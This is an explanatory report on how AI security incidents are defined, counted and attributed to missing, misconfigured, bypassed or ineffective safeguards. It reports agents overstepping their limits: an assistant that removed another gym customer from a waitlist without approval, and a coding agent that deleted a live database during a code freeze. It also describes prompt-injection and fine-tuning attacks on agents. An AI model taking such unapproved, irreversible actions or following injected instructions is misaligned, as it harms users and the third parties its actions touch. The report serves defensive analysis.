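# Attributing AI security incidents to missing or misconfigured safeguards, and counting them

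## AI systems, their safeguards and the ways they fail

An AI security incident is an attack on an AI system, or an unauthorized action by one, that harms data or other systems. For example, outsiders may read private records, an account may be changed without its owner's consent, or a service may stop. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent, limit or detect such harm. They range from a login page to a requirement that a person approve a payment before it is sent.

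Many people attribute AI security incidents to missing basic safeguards. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92 percent of the organizations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls (enforced rules on who or what may reach a system). It traces many of the breaches to weaknesses in the organizations' wider computing environments rather than to flaws in a particular model. In the press, *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) states the finding more strongly, referring to "nearly every AI security incident". *Over-priviledged AI Systems Driving Security Incidents* (Greenberg) quotes the head of Teleport, which sells access-management software: "It's not the AI that's unsafe. It's the access we're giving it."

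If this is true, a company should spend on access management before it spends on a better model, a regulator can do a lot by requiring a list of controls, and most of the blame falls on whoever ran the system. If it is only half true, the same money buys less protection than the company expects, and model developers get too little of the blame. According to IBM, more than half of the organizations in its study plan to invest in AI security and governance tools after their breach. IBM advertises its own data security tools at the bottom of the same page, which is a reason to examine the finding closely, though it doesn't make the finding wrong.

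### The parts of a deployed system

An AI system has several parts that can fail separately. The central part is the model, a program that only takes in text and produces a likely continuation. It cannot open a mailbox or change a file on its own. The application around it supplies instructions and the user's request, and carries out the actions the model's output calls for. Engineers have recently begun calling this layer the harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (United Nations University, 2026) uses the term for both the software and the settings through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its progress through a task and affects things outside itself.

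The application also connects to data and tools such as mailboxes, document stores, databases and web search. To use them, it needs credentials, which are secret keys or tokens that show it is authorized to access each service. The whole system runs in a hosting environment, such as a laptop, a company server or a rented cloud machine, which determines the files and networks it can reach.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a similar list (model, harness, tools, environment) in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). It warns that an attacker can still exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, a tool that permits too much or an exposed environment. Credentials should have their own entry in that list, because an attacker who has the key to a database can get into it without using the model.

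An agent is an application in which the model chooses the actions. A chatbot answers and stops, whereas an agent plans, acts, checks the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that is filing travel receipts when the expense system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap. The agent may then ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. No programmer scripted that step. Agents are useful because they can choose such steps, but this also makes them hard to secure, since nobody can list in advance all the actions that will need checking.

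### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an office AI agent can read staff mail and change the supplier database, which includes bank details. A purchasing clerk asks it to find the latest message from the company's paper supplier and add the supplier's new phone number to the database.

Before a request reaches the model, the application controls access with a login and a rule about which staff may ask for what. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario without this rule. An agent that installs software patches also deletes the firewall logs, because a user outside the IT group slipped that instruction into the request and the agent's permissions allowed it. The application may also use an input filter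 to scan requests for text that looks like an attack.

The request then goes to the model together with the vendor's standing instructions. As a safeguard at this point, developers train the model to refuse some requests and to give the application's instructions more weight than text it finds in a document. Models don't always refuse as trained, and people can undo the training. Stanford researchers found that fine-tuning attacks, which retrain the model a little, got past the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72 percent of cases and of GPT-4o in 57 percent, according to Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026). Neither is among today's strongest models, and a stranger who can only send mail to the office can't retrain the model, so the figures are only loosely relevant to the clerk's agent.

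The model's first output is a call to the mail tool. Whether that call succeeds should depend on permissions that the model cannot alter. Narrow permissions would let the agent read only this clerk's mailbox, without sending or deleting anything. Organizations often grant more. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

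The supplier's message then enters the prompt, which is risky because an outsider wrote the message. The application can filter this text too, and can label it as material to read rather than instructions to follow, but neither measure is reliable.

Next the model requests a change to the database. Permissions can limit this step too. The agent's database account could allow edits to phone numbers but not to bank details. If the system checks permissions only once, at start-up, an attacker can use a permission that should have lapsed. Human confirmation is another safeguard here, with the application showing the clerk the old and new numbers and waiting for approval. In Anthropic's products a user can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". However, people tire of approving things, and Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to the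 prompts when a task has dozens of steps. To address this, Claude Code, its programming agent, shows the whole plan for approval at the start. This is less tiring for the user, but a plan approved before the agent opened the mail cannot take account of what the mail contains.

The change runs in the hosting environment, where isolation should let the agent reach the supplier database but not the payroll server next to it. The agent then reports back to the clerk, and an output filter can hold back private data in the reply. By then, logs should contain the request, the mail, every tool call and the change. Logging doesn't stop an attack on its own, but it can help detect one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that an attacker will probably need several tries, so a run of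 failed tool calls can reveal the attack early.

### Who controls which safeguard

No single company holds all of these. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has tried to settle who answers for what in CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). Simplified a good deal, and put in terms of the clerk's agent, the division looks like this:

| Safeguard | Who builds or supplies it | Who sets it for a given deployment |
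|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Model developer | Model developer |
| Input and output filters | Model developer, platform, application vendor | Application vendor; the deploying organization where the product has a setting for it |
| Access control | Cloud or AI platform | Deploying organization |
| Narrow permissions | Agent platform, application vendor | Application vendor for the design, deploying organization for which data the agent may touch |
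| Isolation | Cloud and agent platforms | Application vendor, or the deploying organization if it hosts the system itself |
| Human confirmation | Application vendor | Deploying organization, sometimes the user |
| Logging | Platform, application vendor | Deploying organization |

Responsibilities overlap more than the columns show. CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, yet it makes the model provider accountable for content filtering and also lists output filtering among the application developer's duties.

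The division of responsibility also depends on what the customer bought. A company that subscribes to a finished product leaves most of the technical work to the provider but still manages the user accounts, data rules and staff policies. One that builds its own application on a provider's model is also responsible for the application's safety system. One that runs a model on rented machines has to supply the guardrails (safeguards that act on a model's inputs, outputs or actions) and the monitoring itself. Microsoft, which sells many finished products, advises customers to start with them. It also notes that a provider may choose whether to offer a security control as a setting. So when a survey reports that a customer lacked a control, the vendor may never have offered it.

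CoSAI works through a case similar to the clerk's, in which an attacker gets past the guardrails of a customer-service chatbot and extracts personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it, and the cloud provider for isolating its tenants from one another. The application developer is responsible for the input checks and data access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data. The organization that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could see. Several of these parties may well be at fault, but without such a division of responsibility, CoSAI observes, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its tenant, and the application team blames the limits of the model.

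### How things go wrong

The chatbot case is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the chat. In indirect injection, as the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man explains, the attacker plants it in a web page or document that someone later asks the model to read. In the clerk's case, an indirect injection would be a line in the supplier's message with an instruction for the agent to also change the bank details.

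The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C thinks the comparison misleads people. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data. A language model receives everything in the prompt as a single run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with no boundary between instructions and data. He expects that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, and he distrusts any product that claims to stop it. Developers can still limit the damage with ordinary software whose restrictions the model cannot override. He repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between two programmers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes text from some party,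 its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, the clerk's agent would lose the right to edit bank details and phone numbers as soon as it opened outside mail. The clerk would then have to confirm the phone number change or make it by hand, which may be why vendors are slow to adopt the rule.

An incident of this sort therefore has at least two explanations, and an investigator can truthfully give either. The model has a weakness that no customer can remove, and somebody gave the agent more power than the task needed.

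Agents also depend on components written by other people, some of which may be malicious. The Australian Signals Directorate describes attackers who publish tools under names close to those of legitimate ones, and says agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance, mail and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the workflow and uses it to gain the power to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under a trusted agent's identity. The Directorate gives no estimate of how often such attacks happen.

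Some incidents bypass the model. A wrong setting can expose stored documents or chat records to strangers, or someone can steal a key and use the database with the agent's access. Keys that never expire, or that several agents share, make this easier. InfoQ (2026) reports from Teleport's survey that 67 percent of organizations still use such static credentials for AI, and that the practice is associated with a 20 percent higher rate of incidents. This correlation may not be causal, since firms that never change their keys may also be careless about other parts of security.

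An agent can also do harm without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made changes in the booking system to reserve places further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The user had approved neither action. This behavior is usually called specification gaming, which means that an agent reaches the stated goal in a way its user did not intend. The agency's advice covers both safeguards that could be considered missing: human confirmation on the user's side, and limits in the booking system to stop a customer's software from doing what no customer should be able to do.

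Shadow AI is the use of AI tools by staff without their organization's approval, typically by pasting work into a personal chatbot account. Any safeguards the tool's maker built in still operate, but the employer has set none of its own and usually has no logs. CoSAI makes the organization accountable for detecting shadow AI. Help Net Security relays survey figures from a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, a body that promotes a security standard for agents. According to the briefing, 63 percent of employees who used AI tools in 2025 pasted sensitive company data into personal accounts, and the average enterprise has about 1,200 unofficial AI applications. It is unclear how the 1,200 figure was reached, since 86 percent of organizations in the same briefing reported no visibility into their AI data flows.

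Shadow AI also differs from the other categories because it describes the circumstances of an incident more than its mechanism. If an employee pastes a database key into an unapproved chatbot, the incident involves both shadow AI and exposed credentials, so whoever keeps the tally must choose one category or count the incident twice.

### Where the numbers come from

Counts of AI security incidents come from vendor surveys, independent databases and company disclosures. Vendor surveys are questionnaires or interview studies that companies publish about problems their own products address. Independent databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect reports of particular events, but Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) caution in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that many attacks are never recorded. Disclosures are affected companies' accounts of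 their own incidents, given to a regulator, a customer or the public, either voluntarily or because a rule requires it.

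## What counts as an AI security incident

The share of AI security incidents that involved a missing safeguard depends on which events count as incidents. The bodies that define the term disagree a good deal, which is easiest to see when their definitions are applied to particular events. Of the five events below, only the Anthropic leak is a specific real event.

- *AI-written phishing.* A criminal has a chatbot write an email that tricks an accountant into giving up a password, then steals money from the firm.
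- *Pasted source code.* A programmer pastes company code into a chatbot that the employer has not approved. Nobody knows whether an outsider has seen it.
- *The Anthropic leak.* In March 2026 a misconfigured content system exposed Anthropic files. No AI system acted.
- *A researcher's demonstration.* Using her own account and her own data, a researcher shows that a hidden instruction can make an email assistant already on sale disclose private mail.
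- *The deleted database.* A company asks an agent to clear out old test records. With no attacker involved, the agent deletes live customer data, and the service goes down for a day.

### Definitions that begin with harm

Many other bodies take their bearings from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out its definitions. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

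- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition of an AI hazard lists the same harms but requires only that the event "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", so near misses count as hazards.

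The accompanying notes count financial loss and damage to an organization's reputation as harm to property, and they include deliberate misuse under "use". The phishing email is therefore an AI incident, even though the chatbot worked as its maker intended, and so is the deleted database. The list doesn't mention confidentiality, so a leak qualifies only if it leads to a listed harm, such as a breach of privacy law or a loss of money. The pasted code is at least a hazard. It is already an incident only if the pasting itself breached somebody's intellectual property rights, which lawyers could dispute.

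The word "circumstance" makes hazards hard to count. Perset and Aranda include elements of a system's design, training and operating context among the possible hazards. On that reading, an agent that can delete live data without confirmation is a hazard as soon as its owner switches it on. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a short explanation of the definitions, describes potential harm in terms of probability and severity, but the definition sets no minimum for either beyond "plausibly". A count of hazards would then include many missing safeguards simply because they are missing, so a finding that most hazards involve missing safeguards would not show a company what causes harm.

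The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, defines an incident more loosely than the OECD does. Its definition covers an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. "Alleged" means that the editors need not establish that the harm occurred, and "implicated" is weaker than the OECD's "leads to". Because "near harm" is enough, an event that the OECD would class as a hazard can count as an incident in this database.

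### Two legal definitions

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording: an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- someone's death, or serious damage to someone's health
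- a "serious and irreversible disruption" to the way critical infrastructure is run
- a breach of duties that EU law imposes in order to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), had quoted the same words the previous October, which shows that the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the definition.

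The Act's list is deliberately similar to the OECD's. Perset and Aranda drew on the draft Act, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the European Commission wants its incident monitoring to match the OECD's framework wherever possible. Two differences between the lists matter for security. First, the Act refers to an incident or malfunctioning of the system and leaves out "use", so it is hard to include a chatbot that works as designed and writes a phishing email. Second, the Act sets a threshold of seriousness for every item except fundamental rights. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so an AI system that malfunctions and exposes customer records could qualify even if nobody is hurt. If it exposed trade secrets, someone would probably have to show serious harm to property.

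The Act doesn't settle how severe an incident must be to count as serious, and it never defines "incident" on its own. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), a legal analysis, treats applying the threshold uniformly as a key problem. DLA Piper reports broad criticism from industry that the terms are vague. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) object that the definition leaves out many harms that common sense would call serious. The duty to report is narrower still. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers only high-risk AI systems and leaves the most powerful general-purpose models to a separate rule.

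The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. This exemption doesn't cover the researcher's demonstration, because the assistant is already on sale, but the demonstration still falls outside the definition because no harm followed. An unreleased agent that damages a stranger's server during a test is harder to classify. Its developer might call the event a laboratory test, while the server's owner could argue that it took place in real-world conditions.

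California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025 and usually called SB 53, applies only to developers of the largest models. Its "critical safety incident" covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The statute reserves the term for certain dangerous uses and behaviors of a model that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
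- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under the California definition, only deception of the developer can qualify without injury or damage. None of the five cases comes close to qualifying. Mengesha and colleagues summarize the law as capturing "catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches, and loss-of-control events", but it covers security breaches more narrowly than that suggests. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights, many people would call it the worst AI security incident to date, but it would not count under the part of the definition that deals with weights until someone was hurt.

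### The computer-security definition

Computer security has had a working definition of an incident for much longer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the one in federal law, which covers any occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It also covers any occurrence that violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, a security policy or an acceptable use policy.

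Exposed data or a broken rule is enough to meet this definition, which has no list of human harms. It therefore includes the Anthropic leak, which every AI-specific definition leaves out. It also includes the phishing, the deleted database and, where the employer has a policy against it, the pasted code. Nobody has to intend harm. An older NIST guide gives the example of a user who exposes sensitive information through file-sharing software. The researcher's demonstration is not an incident, because she attacked her own mailbox, but the same test on a stranger's mailbox would be one.

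The NIST definition doesn't mention AI. A company that wants to count its AI security incidents has to add a condition about how the AI system was involved, and people also disagree about what that condition should be.

### The argument for a separate category

The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers both chatbots that give bad advice and break-ins. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's website that gives its authors' own views, argues that grouping them together frustrates security staff. It sorts reported events into accidents and attacks. In one accident, a British traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a license plate, and officials fined an unrelated person. The attacks include an alleged fraud in China, in which criminals used face-swapping software to get past facial recognition, and a case in which fraudulent prompts allegedly led an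 AI trading agent to transfer 55.5 ETH (a cryptocurrency) out of a wallet.

The argument is that people need different information after a security incident than after other failures. If a facial recognition system fails to recognize some people as human, its developers need to know whom it fails on and why. If burglars alter their faces to become invisible to a home security camera, the makers also need to know how easy the trick is, how many people know it and which other products share the same components. The number of people who know matters because publishing a weakness that attackers already widely know does little extra damage, while publishing a little-known one may help attackers before a patch exists. The OECD's framework doesn't collect this information. The article recommends that the framework either explicitly exclude security reporting or, preferably, add fields that apply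 only to security incidents. It also warns that filling a general form with questions about attack methods would obscure the important facts of an accident with a robot.

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) supply such fields in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, which they have since revised. The OECD article thanks several of them as collaborators, so the two works aren't independent support for the idea. They define an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to one of the harms on the OECD's list.

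The fields came mostly from interviews. In mid-2024 the researchers held calls of 30 to 60 minutes with twelve specialists in AI red teaming (attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses), the security industry, AI governance and market oversight, and asked each for a wish list. Twelve is few, but they relied on a rule from usability research that a small sample brings up all the necessary concepts. They then compared the wishes with existing databases, with the academic literature and with model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish about their models. The result has about thirty fields:

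| Part of the record | What the reporter enters |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, reporter and organization (which may stay anonymous), date, links to related records |
| AI system and vulnerability | Model type and version, intended use, origin of the data, weights and code, system prompt, type of attack, whether the attacker targeted the model alone |
| Circumstances | Stage of the system's life, actual use, hardware, who had access to what, security measures and whether the attacker got around them, fail-safe measures, root cause, malicious intent |
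| Consequences | Rules broken, harm done, effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability, whether other systems may be exposed |

Half of the experts asked for a record of the attacker's intent, a quarter asked for the security measures in place, and only one asked for access rights. Yet the access field is among the most important for checking whether missing access controls cause most incidents. Early readers also called the scheme bureaucratic and objected that reporters might not know some of the facts or might not want to share them outside the company. The researchers answer that users may drop any field, which is practical but means the access field may often be empty.

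Two of the researchers tested the scheme by coding 16 incidents, then revised it. Three researchers then tagged five more incidents, and the team used the Jaccard index to measure agreement between them. The index is the number of tags two people share divided by the number of different tags they used between them. It ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55. This was a mild test, because it covered only five incidents and the human coders had helped to design the form. The coders disagreed most about harm, which Bieringer and colleagues attribute to two coders having less background in the subject. Better guidelines may fix that, but harm is also half of the definition of an incident, so people who disagree about harm will sometimes disagree about whether there was an incident.

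The form is also broader than the definition. One field records whether the event was discovered through an actual breach, red teaming or scientific analysis, and the example entry is "Red teaming". A database built on this form could therefore include events that don't meet the paper's own harm criterion. This matters because the scheme became the basis for a standard at ETSI, a European standards body, in late 2025.

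### An agent with no attacker

The deleted database is a difficult case for separating accidents from attacks. Bieringer and colleagues' definition doesn't mention an attacker, but they record malicious intent to confirm that an event is a security incident, and in their appendix they class incidents without an attack as non-security. By that rule, the deletion is a non-security incident, like the misread shirt.

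The rule makes some sense for decisions about disclosure, but it separates events that belong together in a study of safeguards. If a criminal had planted an instruction that made the agent delete the same records, the customers would have lost the same data, and the same narrow permissions or confirmation step could have saved it. The accident also reveals a weakness an attacker could use, since an agent that deletes live data by mistake may well do so when someone tricks it. The OECD article partly acknowledges this by calling for a clear path for moving a report from safety to security, because people often can't tell at first whether an incident has exposed a vulnerability. Bieringer and colleagues leave agents out of the scheme for now, but in early 2026 they were collecting comments from another 20 experts to add agents.

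Incidents differ in the part the AI system plays. It is a *target* when someone attacks it, a *tool* when a person uses it to attack something else, and an *actor* when it takes the harmful step itself without its owner's authorization. In the trading case, the agent was both a target and an actor, because the attacker targeted it with prompts and it then moved the money. In the face-swapping fraud, one AI system was the tool and another was the target. The AI system that wrote the phishing email was only a tool, and the agent that deleted the database was only an actor. No AI system played any of these parts in the Anthropic leak. A table in the OECD article separates AI systems under attack from AI systems used to attack, but it has no column for actors.

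For questions about safeguards, the most useful count includes attacks on AI systems and unauthorized actions by AI systems, when either harms data or systems. It excludes AI-written phishing, because a firm that loses money to it may have no AI system to secure, and the firm's relevant safeguards are mail filters and passwords. The drawback is that the count misses failures of the chatbot developer's safeguard, which is training the chatbot to refuse requests to write phishing messages.

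"Authorization" also has to mean what the owner or user agreed to, rather than what the system permitted. The agent's credentials were valid and the database accepted the command, so the deletion was authorized in the technical sense. By that standard, an agent with unlimited permissions could never act without authorization, and the companies with the weakest access control would report the fewest incidents. (The policy part of the NIST definition has the same flaw, since a programmer can't break a rule about chatbots if the employer has none.) But what the owner or user agreed to is harder to establish. The company asked the agent to delete test records and probably never told it to spare the live ones, because that seemed too obvious to mention. Most people would call the deletion unauthorized, but they would be judging by what the company meant, and the company has a stake in how the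 deletion is classified.

### From weakness to incident

Bieringer and colleagues use the definition of a vulnerability from the standards body ISO: a weakness in an asset, or in a measure meant to reduce risk, that someone can exploit. One vulnerability in the office agent that reads staff mail and edits supplier records is the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email. A confirmation screen that shows the clerk the wrong account number would be another. The agent, in daily use and able to change bank details without anyone checking, is a hazard.

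If a consultant's test email gets the agent to change the bank details of an invented supplier, that is a demonstrated attack. It proves that the weakness is exploitable, which a theoretical argument cannot do, but it harms nobody and doesn't show how often criminals try the same thing. If a criminal sends the same email and the clerk refuses the change the agent proposes, the office has had a near miss. This is also an attack, because ISO defines an attack as an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. A security company that counts blocked attempts can therefore report a very large number of attacks even if none of them caused a loss.

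Now suppose the change goes through, but an accountant notices it before the next payment. This is an incident under the NIST definition, because the false data compromised the database's integrity. Under the OECD definition, it is a near miss, and therefore a hazard, because the firm has not paid the criminal. If it had, both definitions would classify the event as an incident.

A count of vulnerabilities cannot be converted into a count of incidents. Bieringer and colleagues point out that one vulnerability can lead to many incidents, and that one incident can depend on several vulnerabilities.

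### The same five cases under each definition

| Definition | AI-written phishing | Pasted source code | Anthropic leak | Researcher's demonstration | Deleted database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Yes | Arguable | No | No | Yes |
| OECD incident or hazard | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Arguable | No | Arguable | Yes |
| EU serious incident | Unlikely | Unlikely | No | No | Only if the harm is serious |
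| California critical safety incident | No | No | No | No | No |
| NIST incident | Yes | Yes, if a policy forbids it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bieringer and colleagues | No | No | No | No, though the form has room for it | No |
| Attack on an AI system or unauthorized action by one, with harm to data or systems | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The total ranges from none under the California law to four under the NIST definition. The OECD's incidents and hazards together also total four, but they include the researcher's demonstration instead of the Anthropic leak. Two organizations could therefore publish the same total while disagreeing about two of the five events.

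The choice of definition also changes the percentage of incidents in which safeguards failed, even when the judgment of each case stays the same. Suppose an investigator concludes that the affected company's own safeguards failed in the pasted code, the Anthropic leak and the deleted database, but not in the other two cases. Safeguards then failed in three of the four incidents under the NIST definition, or 75 percent, and in one of the two clear OECD incidents, or 50 percent. If only attacks on AI systems and unauthorized actions by them count, the share is 100 percent, based on one case. These five cases exaggerate the effect because they were chosen for being awkward to classify, but a headline percentage can still change considerably with a choice of definition that few readers will look up.

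People who agree on a definition may still count different things. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two entries, describing two instances of harm. For 2025 they found 12 entries and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Six of the 12 entries concerned individual people, three were composite accounts covering many people, and three reported safety tests. The test reports show that the database includes demonstrations, which is why the table has "Arguable" for the researcher's case.

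Mengesha and colleagues recommend settling the question before counting, in this form: how many events of a stated kind occur in a stated period among a stated group with a stated exposure? For the deleted database, the question might be "Among companies that let agents write to live databases, how many unauthorized deletions occur in a year?" Answering it would require finding out how many companies let agents do this, including those where nothing has gone wrong.

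## Missing, misconfigured, bypassed and ineffective safeguards

People who agree that an event was an incident can still disagree about whether a safeguard failed, and how. Suppose the office agent's supplier database now holds a criminal's account number in place of the paper supplier's. The confirmation step should have prevented this. Any of the following could explain why it didn't:

- *Missing.* The office never installed a confirmation step, although the vendor sells one.
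- *Misconfigured.* The office installed it, but somebody set it to cover new suppliers only, so a change to an existing supplier went straight through.
- *Bypassed.* The settings were right, but the criminal had stolen the database key and made the change without using the agent.
- *Ineffective.* The settings were right and the clerk saw the old and new numbers, but approved the change because the email gave a convincing reason for it.

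The office might also have wanted a filter that reliably distinguishes instructions from ordinary text in a supplier's email, but that safeguard was *unavailable* because nobody makes one.

| State | Test | Remedy | Who usually has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | A stated standard called for the safeguard, someone could have supplied it, and the system had none | Install it | Deploying organization, or the vendor if only the vendor can build it |
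| Misconfigured | The safeguard was there, its settings differed from what the owner intended or a standard requires, and correct settings would have covered the event | Correct the settings and keep checking them | Whoever controls the settings |
| Bypassed | The settings were right, and the event took a route that avoided the safeguard | Close the other route, or move the safeguard to a point every route must cross | Whoever designed the system |
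| Ineffective | The settings were right, the safeguard came into play, and the event went ahead anyway | Replace it, or add a different kind of safeguard behind it | The safeguard's maker, and whoever relied on it |
| Unavailable | On the date of the event, nobody could have obtained a safeguard that stops this kind of event and leaves the system usable | Research, and a smaller role for the system until the research succeeds | Model developers; the deploying organization decides whether to run the system at all |

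These tests need different evidence. An inventory of the system can show that a safeguard was missing. Showing that one was misconfigured requires a record of its settings at the time of the incident, since the owner may have changed them afterward. Distinguishing a bypassed safeguard from an ineffective one usually requires logs. The hardest thing to prove is that no safeguard was available, because that is a claim about everything anyone could have bought or built on a given date.

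Under these definitions, a filter is ineffective if it examines an attacker's request and passes it because of how the request is worded. In ordinary speech, the attacker has "bypassed" the filter, but closing routes around the filter would not help, because the request went through it.

Instructions to an agent are a good example of an ineffective safeguard. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of publicly reported agent failures, describes a coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to make no changes. Taking away the agent's permission to delete would be a better remedy than firmer wording.

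### The McHire password

Each state describes one safeguard, and an incident can involve several safeguards in different states. The McHire case involved at least four safeguards, though people usually describe it as a case of one weak password.

McHire is a hiring website where applicants to McDonald's restaurants chat with a bot called Olivia, made by Paradox.ai. Two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, gained access to it in June 2025. According to their account on ian.sh, *Would you like an IDOR with that*, they first tried prompt injection on Olivia, which failed because the bot seemed limited to preset replies. They then found a login link for Paradox staff and entered "123456" as both username and password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant, which by itself exposed no real applicants.

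The more serious flaw was that the interface supplying applicants' records did not check whether the account requesting a record was allowed to see it. Carroll and Curry write that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have exploited this. A stronger password would have kept strangers out of the test restaurant but left the records open to everyone who already had an account.

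Paradox confirmed both flaws in *Responsible Security Update* (2025). The company had raised its password standards after creating the test account but never updated that account's password. Nobody had logged in to the account since 2019, and it "should have been decommissioned". Paradox's penetration tests, in which testers try to break in with the owner's consent, had not found the flaw in the interface.

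The password was misconfigured, the check on record requests was missing and the penetration tests were ineffective. Paradox also told Krebs on Security (2025) that since 2020 it had required single sign-on (one central login) with a second proof of identity. The site steered McDonald's staff toward single sign-on, but the researchers bypassed it by using the smaller link beside it.

The size of the exposure is also less certain than the headlines suggested. Carroll and Curry report more than 64 million applicants, a figure that seems to come from the serial number of their own test application, about 64.2 million. Paradox says that most of the records contained no personal information and that the researchers viewed the details of five candidates. The case is often listed as an AI security failure, although the chatbot was the only part the researchers tried to get past without success.

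### The standard behind the word "missing"

Every system lacks many possible safeguards, but a safeguard is "missing" only if the system should have had it, so the label depends on a standard. IBM's 2026 finding that 92 percent of organizations with an AI-related breach lacked "proper" access controls also depends on a standard, because somebody had to decide what was proper.

Whether the McHire password counts as a misconfiguration under Paradox's own policy may depend on the year. Krebs on Security notes that Paradox announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits against two security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. When asked how it had passed, the company said that it did not hold its contractors to its internal standards at the time. If a contractor set up the test account, the password may have been allowed in 2019 and become a misconfiguration only when Paradox tightened its policy.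 Because a company with no password rules can't violate them, an owner's policy is a bad standard for comparing companies, though it is a fair one for judging the owner's staff, who knew about it.

The vendor's documentation is the same for every customer. If a vendor tells customers in the manual to restrict an agent's database account, a customer who doesn't has little excuse. But vendors write manuals partly to protect themselves, and if a manual recommended every conceivable precaution, almost any incident would be the customer's fault. Vendors are also unlikely to admit in a manual that the product needs a safeguard they haven't built.

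Industry baselines come from outside both companies. The best known are NIST's AI risk management framework and the risk lists from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. According to Help Net Security, the NIST framework and the international standard ISO 42001 call for risk committees and documentation but don't specify controls such as checks on the parameters of an agent's tool calls. That criticism appears in its coverage of the AIUC-1 Consortium, which promotes its own standard, but an office could still follow such a framework and have no confirmation step.

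OWASP is more concrete about what goes wrong. Its top ten for agentic applications, which Kumar and colleagues use to sort their records, includes "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" and "Identity and Privilege Abuse". Because these categories name risks, two competent engineers could disagree about which controls each one requires. OWASP published the list on December 9, 2025, months after the McHire case, so anyone who applies it to older incidents is judging them by a standard that did not yet exist.

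A legal duty applies whether or not the owner accepts it, but it is usually worded in general terms. The European Union's data protection regulation, for example, requires security measures appropriate to the risk and lets the owner consider the state of the art and the cost. With such wording, nobody can be sure whether a particular agent needed a confirmation step until a regulator or a court decides.

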